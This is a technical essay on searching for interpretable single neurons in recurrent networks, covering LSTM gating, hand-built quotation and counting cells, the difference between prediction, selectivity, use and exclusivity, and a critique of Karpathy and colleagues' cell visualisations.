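# Looking for interpretable single neurons in recurrent neural networks

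## Recurrent networks, hidden units and what it means to track a property

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. At every step it computes a new state from the new input and the old state. Each number in the state is a unit, also called a hidden unit, a neuron or, in one common kind of network, a cell. Training sets the weights that connect these units, and nobody decides in advance what any given unit should stand for. Researchers therefore run text through a trained network and check whether a single unit's value rises and falls with a property a person could name, such as whether the text is inside a quotation or whether the subject of the sentence is singular.

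When a unit does this, people tend to write that it "tracks" quotations. That can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Distinguishing them requires some technical concepts.

### A network that predicts the next character

Suppose a network has to predict the next character of a novel from the characters so far. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) uses this task because its inputs are easy for people to interpret. If the text contains $K$ different characters, each input $x_t$ is a list of $K$ numbers, with a one in the entry for the current character and zeros elsewhere. The network combines $x_t$ with its previous state to get a new state $h_t$, then multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix to get one score per character. A softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, which are the network's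 prediction. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the character that actually comes next.

A recurrent network reads each character only once. To give a closing quotation mark a sensible probability two hundred characters after the opening one, it must keep some trace of the opening mark in its state. The task does not determine where in the state that trace is stored.

In the simplest recurrent network the update is

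$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + R h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $W$ and $R$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a list of constants, and $\tanh$ squashes each number separately into the range from −1 to 1. Every unit's new value depends on the current character and on the old values of all the units, its own included. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described an early network of this kind, in which extra "context units" hold a copy of the hidden units' last values and feed it back in alongside the next input.

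A network like this recomputes its whole state at each step, so it has trouble keeping a value unchanged. It is also hard to train over long gaps. Training passes an error signal backward through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) analysed how the signal tends to vanish or blow up exponentially as the gap grows. With a factor of 0.9 per step, less than a billionth of the signal is left after 200 steps. The paper's remedy, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, gives each unit a protected store with gates around it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that it is called a gate because it multiplies another value, letting all of it through at 1 and none at 0.

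Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, give the standard update with separate weights for each part. Without the optional "peephole" connections from the store to the gates, and with $h$ for the output, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
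c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps a number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element, so each unit has its own three gate values. The cell state $c_t$ stores content, and the candidate $z_t$ is possible new content. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell state, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state $h_t$. The prediction and all the gates at the next step depend on the cell state only through $h_t$. The 1997 design had no forget gate. *Learning to forget* (2000) added it because a cell that cannot reset itself may grow indefinitely on a continuous stream of input.

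Karpathy and colleagues remark that it is simple to write down toy weights for a cell that tracks quotations, and doing so shows what the gates are for. Suppose a text uses different opening and closing marks. The forget gate of one cell has a constant of 8 and a weight of −16 on both marks, so it is about 0.9997 on ordinary characters and near zero on a mark. The input gate has the opposite signs. The candidate has a large positive weight on the opening mark and a large negative one on the closing mark, and all other weights into the two gates and the candidate are zero. An opening mark then erases the cell's stored value and writes roughly +1. Ordinary characters leave this value nearly unchanged (more than nine tenths of it remains after 200 of them), and a closing mark replaces it with roughly −1. This construction doesn't show that training ever finds such weights, though Karpathy and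 colleagues did report a quotation cell in a trained LSTM.

An LSTM unit has two values at each step, one in $c$ and one in $h$. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes $c$ as the slow part of the state and $h$ as the fast part. When the output gate is closed, a unit can hold 0.9 in $c$ while its value in $h$ is zero. A claim about "unit 17" of an LSTM is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies which value they examined.

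### Directions, probes and interventions

A unit's value at one step is its activation. A direction is a weighted combination of units, $w \cdot h = \sum_k w_k h_k$, and a single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations while the network stays fixed. For a yes-or-no property, a common choice is $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, so training the probe means searching for a direction.

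Unlike probing, ablation and clamping change the network. Ablating a unit means removing its contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, and then seeing what the network gets wrong. Clamping a unit means holding it at a chosen value while the network runs and watching how the output changes.

Ablating a unit by setting it to zero is not necessarily neutral, because the effect depends on the values the unit normally takes. If a unit sits at +0.9 inside quotations and −0.9 outside, it hardly ever takes the value zero, and the rest of the network has had little or no training on it. If the unit sits at 1 inside and 0 outside, setting it to zero fixes it at its "outside" value, so the ablation can do damage only inside quotations.

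### Four claims in one phrase

Somebody who writes that a neuron tracks a property X may be claiming any of the following.

1. Prediction: an observer can predict X from the unit's activation.
2. Selectivity: the unit responds to X and to little else.
3. Use: the network uses the unit for X.
4. Exclusivity: no other part of the network carries X.

Saying that a hidden unit predicts a property is a very weak claim. *Use and usability* (2026) surveys what different fields mean by "representation". The lowest level it describes includes any internal state that carries information about something, whether or not anything uses it. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

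Suppose a network that reads novels has a unit whose activation is high inside quotations and parentheses and low everywhere else. In a sample of 1,000 characters, 300 fall inside quotations, 20 inside parentheses and the rest in neither. An observer who guesses "quotation" whenever the unit is high will be right for 980 of the 1,000 characters. The unit predicts quotations well in this sample, but it is not selective for them, because it responds to text enclosed by either pair of marks. The observer would make many more mistakes in a text full of parentheses.

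Even if unit 17 were changed to ignore parentheses and everything else except quotations, the network might not use it. If all the unit's outgoing weights were zero, ablating it would change no output. The unit would then meet the criteria of prediction and selectivity, but not use. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes this distinction for attention heads, which are components of transformers, a different kind of network. There, information is decodable if a probe can predict a label from an activation, and a component is necessary if removing it reliably damages a behaviour. Information can be decodable without the network using it, and showing that a component is necessary does not identify the information it carries.

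A network can also use a unit to predict a property that the unit does not track selectively. Suppose unit 17 tracks both quotations and the distance to the end of the line, and the network uses it to predict closing quotation marks and line breaks. Ablating the unit would then worsen both kinds of prediction, and a researcher who measured only the closing marks would mistake it for a neuron that tracks only quotations.

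A network can also use a unit that does not predict the property on its own. Suppose units 17 and 40 are each +1 or −1 equally often, the text is inside a quotation exactly when they have the same sign, and a further layer compares them. Unit 17 alone then gives no information about quotations, because it is +1 half the time both inside and outside them, but the network still depends on it to detect them. A search that tests how well each unit alone predicts quotations will miss both units.

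Finally, suppose the clean unit, unit 17, is connected to the output, and so is a copy of it, unit 203. Unit 17 is then predictive, selective and in use, but not exclusive. If either unit is enough to produce the closing mark, ablating unit 17 does no visible harm, and it is easy to conclude, wrongly, that the network doesn't use it. This problem also arises in current work on transformers. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites findings of backup components that take over after an ablation, and takes them to suggest that a single ablation can understate or overstate a component's role.

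Exclusivity is by far the hardest of the four to establish, because it is a claim about everything else in the network. Even if a probe trained on all the other units fails, those units may still encode the property. A linear probe, for example, fails on the same-sign code of units 17 and 40 even when it is given both units.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that selectivity and causal contribution are evidence about different questions, and that neither alone establishes how a computation is organised. Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty for longer. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) observes that few studies cover every aspect of what neuroscientists mean by a representation, and that strong evidence comes only from combining several studies.

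### Local and distributed codes

Searching for single interpretable units makes most sense if a network represents each property with its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

Four units are enough to show the difference between a local and a distributed code. Let $q$ be +1 inside a quotation and −1 outside, and let $p$ be +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. In the local code, unit A equals $q$, unit B equals $p$, and units C and D are zero. In the distributed code, A and C both equal $(q+p)/2$, and B and D both equal $(q-p)/2$.

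| Situation | Local code (A, B, C, D) | Distributed code (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| inside, plural | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| inside, singular | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| outside, plural | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0, −1 |
| outside, singular | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, −1, 0 |

Both codes hold the same information. In the distributed one, half the sum of the four units gives $q$, and $(A - B + C - D)/2$ gives $p$, so a linear probe on all four can recover either property without error. If the four situations are equally common, the best guess from any single unit, about either quotations or the number of the subject, is right only 75 per cent of the time.

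Ablation also affects the two codes differently. In the local code, zeroing A removes all information about the quotation but doesn't affect the subject's number. In the distributed code, zeroing A shrinks half the sum from 1 to 0.5 in one situation and from −1 to −0.5 in another, but the sign stays correct in all four situations. A researcher who ablated these units one at a time would find none that matters for quotations, even though the network follows quotations perfectly.

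The distributed code here is the local code seen from rotated axes. Olah (2023), in the informal note *Distributed Representations*, sets this case aside as trivial because rotation preserves the geometry. But rotation matters to anyone who inspects units one by one, because the units are the axes. Other distributed codes arise when a network has more independent concepts than units. As *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out, such a network cannot give each concept its own perpendicular direction, so concepts have to share units.

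Olah also warns against relying too heavily on probes. A code might have one unit for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle, red square and blue circle. A linear probe for "red" will succeed, because it can add up all the red units. But the code has no unit for red alone, and Olah would not say it has a "red" feature.

### The steps of a search

In a typical search, the researcher first runs text through the trained network and records the value of every unit at every character. For 100,000 characters and 512 units, this produces about 51 million numbers.

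Next the researcher has to pick a unit. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, distinguish two ways to do this. The researcher can start from a property and rank the units by how well they match it, or start from a unit and look for a property that fits. Ranking requires labels, so it can only find properties that someone thought of beforehand.

If a unit was not chosen for a particular property, the researcher then has to name the property it tracks, usually by reading its top-activating inputs, the passages on which its activation is highest, and deciding what they have in common. All the evidence up to this point concerns prediction and selectivity. To test whether the network uses the unit, the researcher ablates or clamps it and compares the damage with that caused by doing the same to randomly chosen units.

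The last step is to count how many units the researcher examined and how many passed. Showing the units that fit an interpretation without giving these counts is cherry-picking, even if every unit shown is genuine. Pictures of four passing units would look the same whether the researcher examined ten units or five thousand, but those are very different findings about the network.

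## Why one unit might carry a property by itself

Inspecting units one at a time assumes that individual units, the axes of the network's hidden state, can be meaningful. Whether they can depends on how the network updates that state. A purely linear network has no special axes, but an LSTM applies its gates to each unit separately, which makes every axis special. This still doesn't guarantee that any axis corresponds to a property we can name.

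### Rotating a linear network

Take the simple recurrent network and remove the tanh. With $y_t$ for the output scores and $V$ for the matrix that produces them, it becomes

$$h_t = W x_t + R h_{t-1} + b, \qquad y_t = V h_t$$

Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so that $Q^\top Q = I$, and define a rotated state $h'_t = Q h_t$. Multiplying the update by $Q$, and slipping $Q^\top Q$ in front of the old state, gives

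$$h'_t = (QW)\,x_t + (QRQ^\top)\,h'_{t-1} + Qb, \qquad y_t = (VQ^\top)\,h'_t$$

Rotating the hidden state of a linear recurrent network, and adjusting the weights to match, gives another linear recurrent network that produces exactly the same outputs for every text. Suppose unit 1 of the original network equals the quotation signal $q$ and unit 2 equals the number signal $p$. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the two units hold $(q-p)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(q+p)/\sqrt{2}$, and neither tracks only quotations. The sum of the squared weights is the same in both networks, so a penalty on large weights doesn't favour either. A unit in such a network is therefore no more likely to track quotations than a random direction.

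A weak exception is that some training methods, including the RMSProp method Karpathy and colleagues used, rescale the adjustment to each weight separately, which treats the axes differently from other directions. But this is a side effect of training, and the network's computation doesn't depend on it.

### What gating rules out

An LSTM multiplies each unit by its own gate, which breaks the symmetry between single units and mixtures of them. Suppose two cell values, A and B, both equal 1, and the forget gates keep A and erase B. The values become 1 and 0. The same two units can also be described by $u=(A+B)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v=(A-B)/\sqrt{2}$. Before the step, $u$ is 1.41 and $v$ is 0; afterwards, both are 0.71. If $u$ and $v$ were units, a forget gate would have to turn 0 into 0.71 by multiplication, which is impossible.

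The general argument takes one more line. Write $D_f$ for the diagonal matrix with the forget gates on its diagonal. In rotated coordinates, keeping and erasing means multiplying by $QD_fQ^\top$. For the rotated network to be an LSTM with a gate for each unit, this matrix must also be diagonal. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is

$$\sum_i Q_{ji}\,Q_{ki}\,f_i$$

and this must be zero whenever $j \neq k$. If the gates can vary independently, every term must vanish separately, so no old unit $i$ may contribute to two new units. The only rotations left are those that reorder the units or flip their signs. Stretching a unit would survive the gates, but the tanh between the cell state and the hidden state excludes it, because $\tanh(2c)$ is not a fixed multiple of $\tanh(c)$. Flipping a sign is harmless: negate the weights into the unit's candidate and all the weights that read the unit, and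 nothing else changes.

The tanh also fixes the axes of a network without gates, though less firmly. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line (it maps 0.1 to 0.0997), so a tanh network whose units stay at small values behaves almost like a linear one.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for brains. Constraints on single neurons, such as firing rates that cannot be negative, break the rotational symmetry. Only constraints that differ from one neuron to another break the symmetry under reordering. The units of an LSTM all follow the same rule, so it has no constraints of this second kind. If unit 17 tracks quotations after one training run, unit 203 may track them after another run on the same text, with the sign reversed.

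### A quotation cell that flips

The toy cell in the previous section needed different opening and closing quotation marks. The straight mark used in plain text files both opens and closes a quotation, so a cell has to flip whenever one appears. To flip, it needs its previous value, which reaches the candidate through the hidden state.

The following weights do this. The forget gate has a constant of 4.6 and a weight of −16.6 on the quotation mark, which puts it at 0.99 on ordinary characters and practically 0 on a mark. The input gate has a constant of −12 and a weight of +24 on the mark, so it is practically 0 on ordinary characters and 1 on a mark. The output gate stays open. The candidate has a single weight, −4, on the cell's own last output, so it always has the opposite sign to the stored value:

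$$z_t = \tanh(-4\,h_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t)$$

Let the cell start at −1, for "outside". (From a start at exactly zero it would never leave zero, because the candidate would be zero too.) On the text `a "hi" b` it goes through these values:

| Character | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99 | 0 | 0.995 | −0.990 |
| space | 0.99 | 0 | 0.995 | −0.980 |
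| " | 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| h | 0.99 | 0 | −0.995 | 0.985 |
| i | 0.99 | 0 | −0.995 | 0.975 |
| " | 0 | 1 | −0.995 | −0.995 |
| space | 0.99 | 0 | 0.995 | −0.985 |
| b | 0.99 | 0 | 0.995 | −0.975 |

The candidate proposes a flip at every character, and the input gate blocks it everywhere except at the marks.

The hand-built cell loses one per cent of its value at each ordinary character. This loss is negligible over two letters, but Karpathy and colleagues show a quotation cell that kept track through a quotation of about 230 characters. Over that distance, a forget gate of 0.99 would leave about 10 per cent of the value ($0.99^{230} \approx 0.099$), while a gate of 0.999 would leave about 79 per cent. The decay also affects the next flip. With a gate of 0.99, the hand-built cell is down to about 0.10 when the closing mark arrives, and the mark writes −0.37 instead of almost −1. With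 a gate of 0.999, it writes −0.99.

A quotation cell needs a forget gate very close to 1. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells in their trained LSTMs whose forget gates were open almost all the time, and they describe these cells as nearly perfect integrators. However, they counted a gate as open if it was above 0.9, and a cell whose gate stayed at 0.9 would lose practically everything it stored within 230 characters. The gate statistics are compatible with long memory, but the cell's own activity along the text is better evidence for it.

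### Cells that count

Counting needs different gate settings. If the forget and input gates are both 1, the update becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + z_t$, and the cell counts up when the candidate $z_t$ is +1 and down when it is −1.

Researchers have studied such cells with artificial languages, where the right answer depends on a count. The language $a^nb^n$ contains strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. One counter is enough to recognise it. The counter goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b, and must be at zero at the end. The language $a^nb^nc^n$ needs two counters. Gers and Schmidhuber reported in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001) that LSTMs learned both kinds of language, and that to their knowledge no recurrent network had learned $a^nb^nc^n$ before.

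Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, looked for the units that count. They trained LSTMs with ten units on $a^nb^n$, with $n$ up to 100, and on $a^nb^nc^n$, with $n$ up to 50, then plotted all ten cell values along a string. On $a^{100}b^{100}c^{100}$, two counting units stand out. The $a^nb^n$ network was reliable up to $n=256$, then began to accept strings with one b too many. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to gates that don't quite reach 0 or 1, which makes the count drift. For example, a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b is off by 1 after 100 of each.

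Weiss and colleagues ran the same experiment on the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler gated network in which one gate sets how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. The two shares add up to 1, so every value stays between −1 and 1 and no unit can count without limit. A GRU could have a unit like the quotation cell, which never needs to keep and write at once. But the GRU trained on $a^nb^n$ wrongly accepted strings with an extra b from $n=39$, well inside its training range, and they found no clear counting units in it. On random test strings, the LSTMs were right 100 and 98.6 per cent of the time on the two languages, and the GRUs were right about 87 per cent of the time on both.

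These experiments show that ordinary training can find a one-unit solution that the gates make easy, but the conditions were very favourable, with ten units and a task that was only counting. A network can also count without a counting unit. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) studied simple recurrent networks, which have no gates. In one case the network held the count in something like an explicit store, while in others the count was implicit in the path of the whole state, which depended on slight displacements.

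### Mixed codes in an LSTM

Gating permits a code aligned with the units but doesn't require one. Suppose two cells hold $(q+p)/2$ and $(q-p)/2$, the mixed code of the previous section. When a quotation opens, $q$ goes from −1 to +1, so both cells must rise by 1. With the forget gates at 1, an LSTM can add 1 to each cell and subtract it at the closing mark. The information about the subject's number stays intact throughout, and neither cell tracks quotations by itself.

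A code that mixes two properties across two cells is awkward when the network has to discard one property and keep the other. For example, the subject's number no longer matters at the end of a sentence, but the quotation may continue. With separate units, the network can discard the number by closing one forget gate. In the mixed code, closing either gate damages both properties, so the network has to work out the current value of $p$ from both cells and subtract it. Separate units are therefore convenient for properties that begin and end at different times. Properties that always begin and end together don't get this benefit, because their gates can open and close together, and multiplying both cells by equal forget gates leaves any mixture of the two intact.

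The architecture only makes specialised units possible. Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation for why training might favour them, one based on the task and the other on a penalty for activity.

### Holding several items at once

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, argue that a network can learn selective units because it has to hold several words in short-term memory at once. The words share the same units, and distributed patterns become ambiguous when they are added together. Suppose four words have the patterns (1,1,0,0), (0,0,1,1), (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1) over four units. The first two add up to (1,1,1,1), and so do the last two, so nobody can tell from the sum which pair the network stored. If each word has its own unit, every pair gives a different sum. The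 paper reports that a recurrent network trained to hold several words at once learned units for single letters and single words, and that it learned more of these units when it had to hold more words. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, gives an example from that network, a unit among 200 that responded selectively to the word "cot".

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, then separated the possible causes. They trained a recurrent network with 200 units and no gates to repeat three-letter words, either singly or in lists of up to nine. Each letter came from a set of ten, which makes 1,000 possible words, and the training vocabulary had either 30 or 300 of them. After training, they recorded every unit's response to all 1,000 words. A unit's selectivity score for a letter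 is its lowest activation on any word with the letter minus its highest activation on any word without it. A score of 1 means the unit is a perfect letter detector, and any score above 0 means every word with the letter activates the unit more than any word without it.

Only one of the four conditions, lists from the large vocabulary, produced selective units. In that condition, 33 of the 200 units had scores above 0.1 or below -0.1, and together they covered 23 of the 30 letters. Five repetitions gave the same pattern. This network could also repeat lists of words it had never seen, while the one trained on lists from the small vocabulary could not. Bowers and colleagues suggest that with 30 words the network resolved ambiguous sums by guessing familiar words, and that this no longer worked with 300. Having to hold several items was therefore not enough to produce selective units.

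A unit's selectivity was also a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. When Bowers and colleagues removed selective units one at a time, the network failed on about a quarter of the words for which they predicted a failure, and on almost none of the others. Removing the unit with the highest score, 0.99 for the letter "i", had no effect, while removing another "i" unit with a score of 0.42 made the network fail on every word containing that letter. A redundant copy might explain why the network still worked without the first "i" unit, but not why it also worked without the only unit selective for "x".

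Later work from the same university casts doubt on the argument. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) varied the pressure from superposition, in experiments that included LSTMs, and found that more pressure did not produce more highly selective units. A more systematic relation between inputs and outputs did raise selectivity in his experiments. Bowers also notes that networks often learn highly selective units when they process one item at a time. In one of his examples, a network without recurrence trained to identify faces had 16 units out of 500 that each responded to a single person. Holding several items at once may encourage selective units in some networks, but it is not the only cause, and the size of its effect in an LSTM that reads novels is unknown.

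### The cost of mixing

The other answer starts from two constraints on real neurons: firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves that in a linear code for independent quantities, each unit represents at most one quantity in the nonnegative solution that uses the least energy.

A unit may carry one property by itself because mixing properties can raise the baseline it needs to keep its activity from falling below zero. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. A unit that carries $e_1$ alone needs a baseline of 1. A unit that carries $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ varies just as much, but its signal can fall to −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4, as does a partner that carries $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2$. If the penalty is the average squared activity, it totals about 2.7 for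 the two specialised units and about 4.6 for the two mixed ones.

Whittington and colleagues' second theorem covers networks that see only mixtures of the underlying quantities. A corrected version of the paper restricts this theorem to linear codes and gives a nonlinear counterexample. In it, one unit holds the positive part of a mixture and another holds the negative part, so neither needs a baseline. Every unit carries a mixture, yet the code uses half as much energy as the best linear one. For nonlinear networks, the paper relies on experiments, in which the same two constraints led to specialised units.

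Two properties need not be independent to get separate units. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derive the exact condition for linear codes in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, and it depends mostly on which extreme values occur together. Suppose two uncorrelated quantities each range from −1 to 1, and one unit carries their sum. If both can be −1 at once, the unit needs a baseline of 2. Its squared baseline is then 4, while two separate units total only $1+1=2$, so separate units are more efficient. If instead one quantity is always 0 when the other is at an extreme, the mixed unit needs a baseline of only 1. Its squared baseline is then 1, and the mixed unit is more efficient. By the same condition, quotations and grammatical number in text should get separate units as long as singular and plural subjects both occur inside and outside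 quotations, even if some combinations are much rarer than others.

Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in recurrent networks. They trained networks with nonnegative units and a penalty on activity to produce two waves at once. When one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, some extreme combinations never occurred, and units mixed the two waves. Units specialised when the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, because all combinations eventually occurred. Nonlinear recurrent networks showed the same pattern. The exact theory assumes that the network reproduces its quantities perfectly, so a single data point can determine whether units mix or specialise. When they allowed some error, very rare combinations no longer affected the result.

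In one of their simulations, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded only one object. An observer who knew of only two of the objects would have concluded that the units for the third were mixtures of the other two. Similarly, when a researcher labels text and looks for matching units, a unit that looks mixed may be selective for something the researcher did not label.

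Neither theory covers the LSTMs in which researchers have looked for quotation cells. An LSTM's hidden values range from −1 to 1, so its units don't need a baseline, and its training normally doesn't penalise activity. When Whittington and colleagues removed any one of their constraints from a linear network, mixed units reappeared. The argument for specialised units in an LSTM therefore still rests on the convenience of separate gates, and how often trained LSTMs use their gates this way is an empirical question.

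### What a single unit offers in practice

Single units would appeal to researchers even if they were only occasionally interpretable. A linear probe on 512 units has 513 numbers to fit, and it may succeed by combining information that the network never combines. Reading a single unit requires a threshold but no training, although choosing the best of 512 units is also a kind of fitting. A unit also has a value at every character, so a researcher can see where in the text it changes.

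A single unit also has its own gates. In the hand-built cell, the input gate opens only at quotation marks, which shows what can change the stored value. A direction spread over twenty units depends on twenty input gates, which may open at different characters.

A researcher can intervene on the unit just as directly, but has to choose whether to change its cell state or its hidden value $h$. Suppose the researcher sets the hand-built unit's cell state to +1 in the middle of text outside quotation marks. Ten characters later it is still 0.90, and the next opening quotation mark flips it to −0.99, so from then on it is wrongly negative inside quotations and positive outside them. If the researcher changes only $h$, the cell state stays at −1, and $h$ is negative again one character later.

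## Reading one unit's activity along a text

A unit has a value at every character, so the simplest way to inspect it is to print a text and colour each character by that value. Karpathy and colleagues presented their quotation cell this way. Such pictures are useful for guessing what a unit tracks, but they are weak evidence that the guess is right.

### From values to colours

The researcher runs a text through the trained network and colours each character according to the unit's value after the network processes it. Karpathy and colleagues used a scale from red at −1 to blue at +1. The researcher then reads the coloured text, looking for something that begins and ends where the colour changes.

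The hand-built quotation cell from the previous section would colour the text `a "hi" b` red up to the first space, blue from the opening mark to the letter i, and red again from the closing mark onward. Each colour shows the cell's value after the network has read that character, so each quotation mark already has the new colour. In a trained network, the researcher has hundreds of units to look through, and most show no pattern this clear.

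### Two texts and their cells

Karpathy and colleagues chose two texts with very different amounts of structure. Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3,258,246 characters) is almost entirely plain English. The Linux kernel's source code is full of brackets, comments and indented blocks. They shuffled the kernel's files and joined them into one text of 6,206,996 characters. They kept about 300,000 characters of each text for testing.

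They trained LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks with one, two or three layers on each text. (In a network with several layers, each layer reads the hidden state of the one below.) The one-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 cells, and each of the other networks had about as many weights as one of these LSTMs, from 50,000 to 1.3 million. The coloured passages come from the best LSTM for each text. Judging by the test results, that was a three-layer network for the novel and a two-layer network for the code. Their weight counts imply roughly 700 and 600 cells.

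One cell in these networks starts each line at a high value and slowly decays with each character until the next line break. Another turns on inside quotations. In C code, some cells turn on inside the condition of an `if` statement, and others inside comments and strings. Another becomes more active as the code is indented more deeply.

The study was meant to settle whether ordinary training ever produces weights like those of a hand-built quotation cell. One clear example in a trained network is enough to show that it does, and the pictures provide examples. We can't tell from the pictures how common such cells are or how accurately they work.

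Karpathy and colleagues also compared the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from the 20 before it. The LSTM was distinctly better at predicting the line breaks in the novel, which come about every 70 characters. Twenty characters are too few to measure a line of that length, so the LSTM must keep some record of how long the current line is. The comparison tests the whole network, so it doesn't show that the line-length cell holds this record, though the cell looks well suited to it. The result would be the same if the record were spread over fifty cells and the line-length cell had no outgoing weights.

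### Holding on for 230 characters

The quotation cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, which is surprising because Karpathy and colleagues passed the error signal back through only 100 characters during training.

Suppose the network gives a low probability to a closing quotation mark 230 characters after the opening one. When training adjusts the weights, it traces this error back through only 100 characters, so it never reaches the opening mark. The error therefore can't directly train the cell's response to that mark, and the network must have learned the behaviour from something else.

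Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first learned from patterns shorter than 100 characters and then generalised to longer ones. The hand-built cell makes this plausible because its weights amount to a rule, "keep the value on ordinary characters and flip it at a mark", that doesn't depend on length.

A cell that tracks short quotations does not necessarily track longer ones. With a forget gate of 0.99, a cell keeps 45 per cent of its value over 80 characters, which might well be enough to predict the closing quotation mark, but only about 10 per cent over 230. So either the trained cell's forget gate was closer to 1 than short quotations require, or other units helped to refresh its value.

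One passage isn't enough to show how often the cell retains information for this long. The closest thing to a measurement is a comparison of the LSTM with the 20-character model on closing braces in C code, which can end blocks that began hundreds of characters earlier. The LSTM's advantage grew until the opening and closing braces were about 60 characters apart, then slowly shrank. So on average, the network did lose information over long distances, at least about braces.

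### The estimate of 5 per cent

Karpathy's May 2015 blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* gives the only figure for how many cells looked interpretable. He estimated that about 5 per cent had learned something interesting and interpretable, while a large portion did nothing he could interpret.

The post shows further examples from an LSTM trained on the source text of Wikipedia. One neuron is active only inside web addresses. Another is active inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but turns on only after the second bracket. A third changes steadily from the start of a link to its end, and a fourth drops sharply after the first "w" of "www". Karpathy introduces these four as neurons he found interesting or interpretable and adds that many others aren't, though at one point he describes the coloured neuron as "randomly chosen".

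The 5 per cent estimate is hard to interpret because the post doesn't tie it to a particular network, state how many cells he examined, or define "interpretable". It would mean about 77 units in a network with three layers of 512, like the one he trained on Shakespeare, but about 26 in a single layer of 512. If a cell is on in nine quotations out of ten and also in half of all parentheses, one reader might count it as a quotation cell and another might not. A second judge would have shown how much such disagreements affect the estimate, but the post doesn't mention one. A reader who looks through hundreds of cells will also find some that match a property by chance.

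Neither the post nor the paper reports ablating or clamping any of these cells. Karpathy writes that the LSTM is "likely using" a neuron to remember whether it is inside a web address, but the picture shows only that the neuron's activity predicts this in the passage shown. He acknowledged that many of his conclusions were "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is huge and largely distributed. That caution seems right, and his estimate is best read as one experienced person's impression.

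### What the colours hide

The blog post colours text by the hidden state $h$, after the output gate, while the paper colours it by $\tanh(c)$, before the gate. A cell that stores a large value behind a nearly closed output gate would therefore look strongly coloured in the paper and nearly neutral in the post. The paper's picture would not show that the rest of the network receives almost nothing from the cell. This is a realistic worry, because Karpathy and colleagues found no cell whose output gate was consistently open or closed.

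Colouring by $\tanh(c)$ also flattens large values. When a counting cell rises from 3 to 100, its colour value only rises from 0.995 to 1, so the text looks uniformly blue.

Small differences are just as easy to miss. A unit might be at 0.9 inside quotations when the subject is singular and at 0.8 when it is plural. Nobody would see that difference in a coloured text, but an output weight of 10 would turn it into a difference of 1 in a character's score, which multiplies the odds of that character by about 2.7. A unit can therefore look like a pure quotation detector and still carry another property that the network uses. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) regard colour as a poor way to show the values of units, so they plot each unit as a line whose height shows its value.

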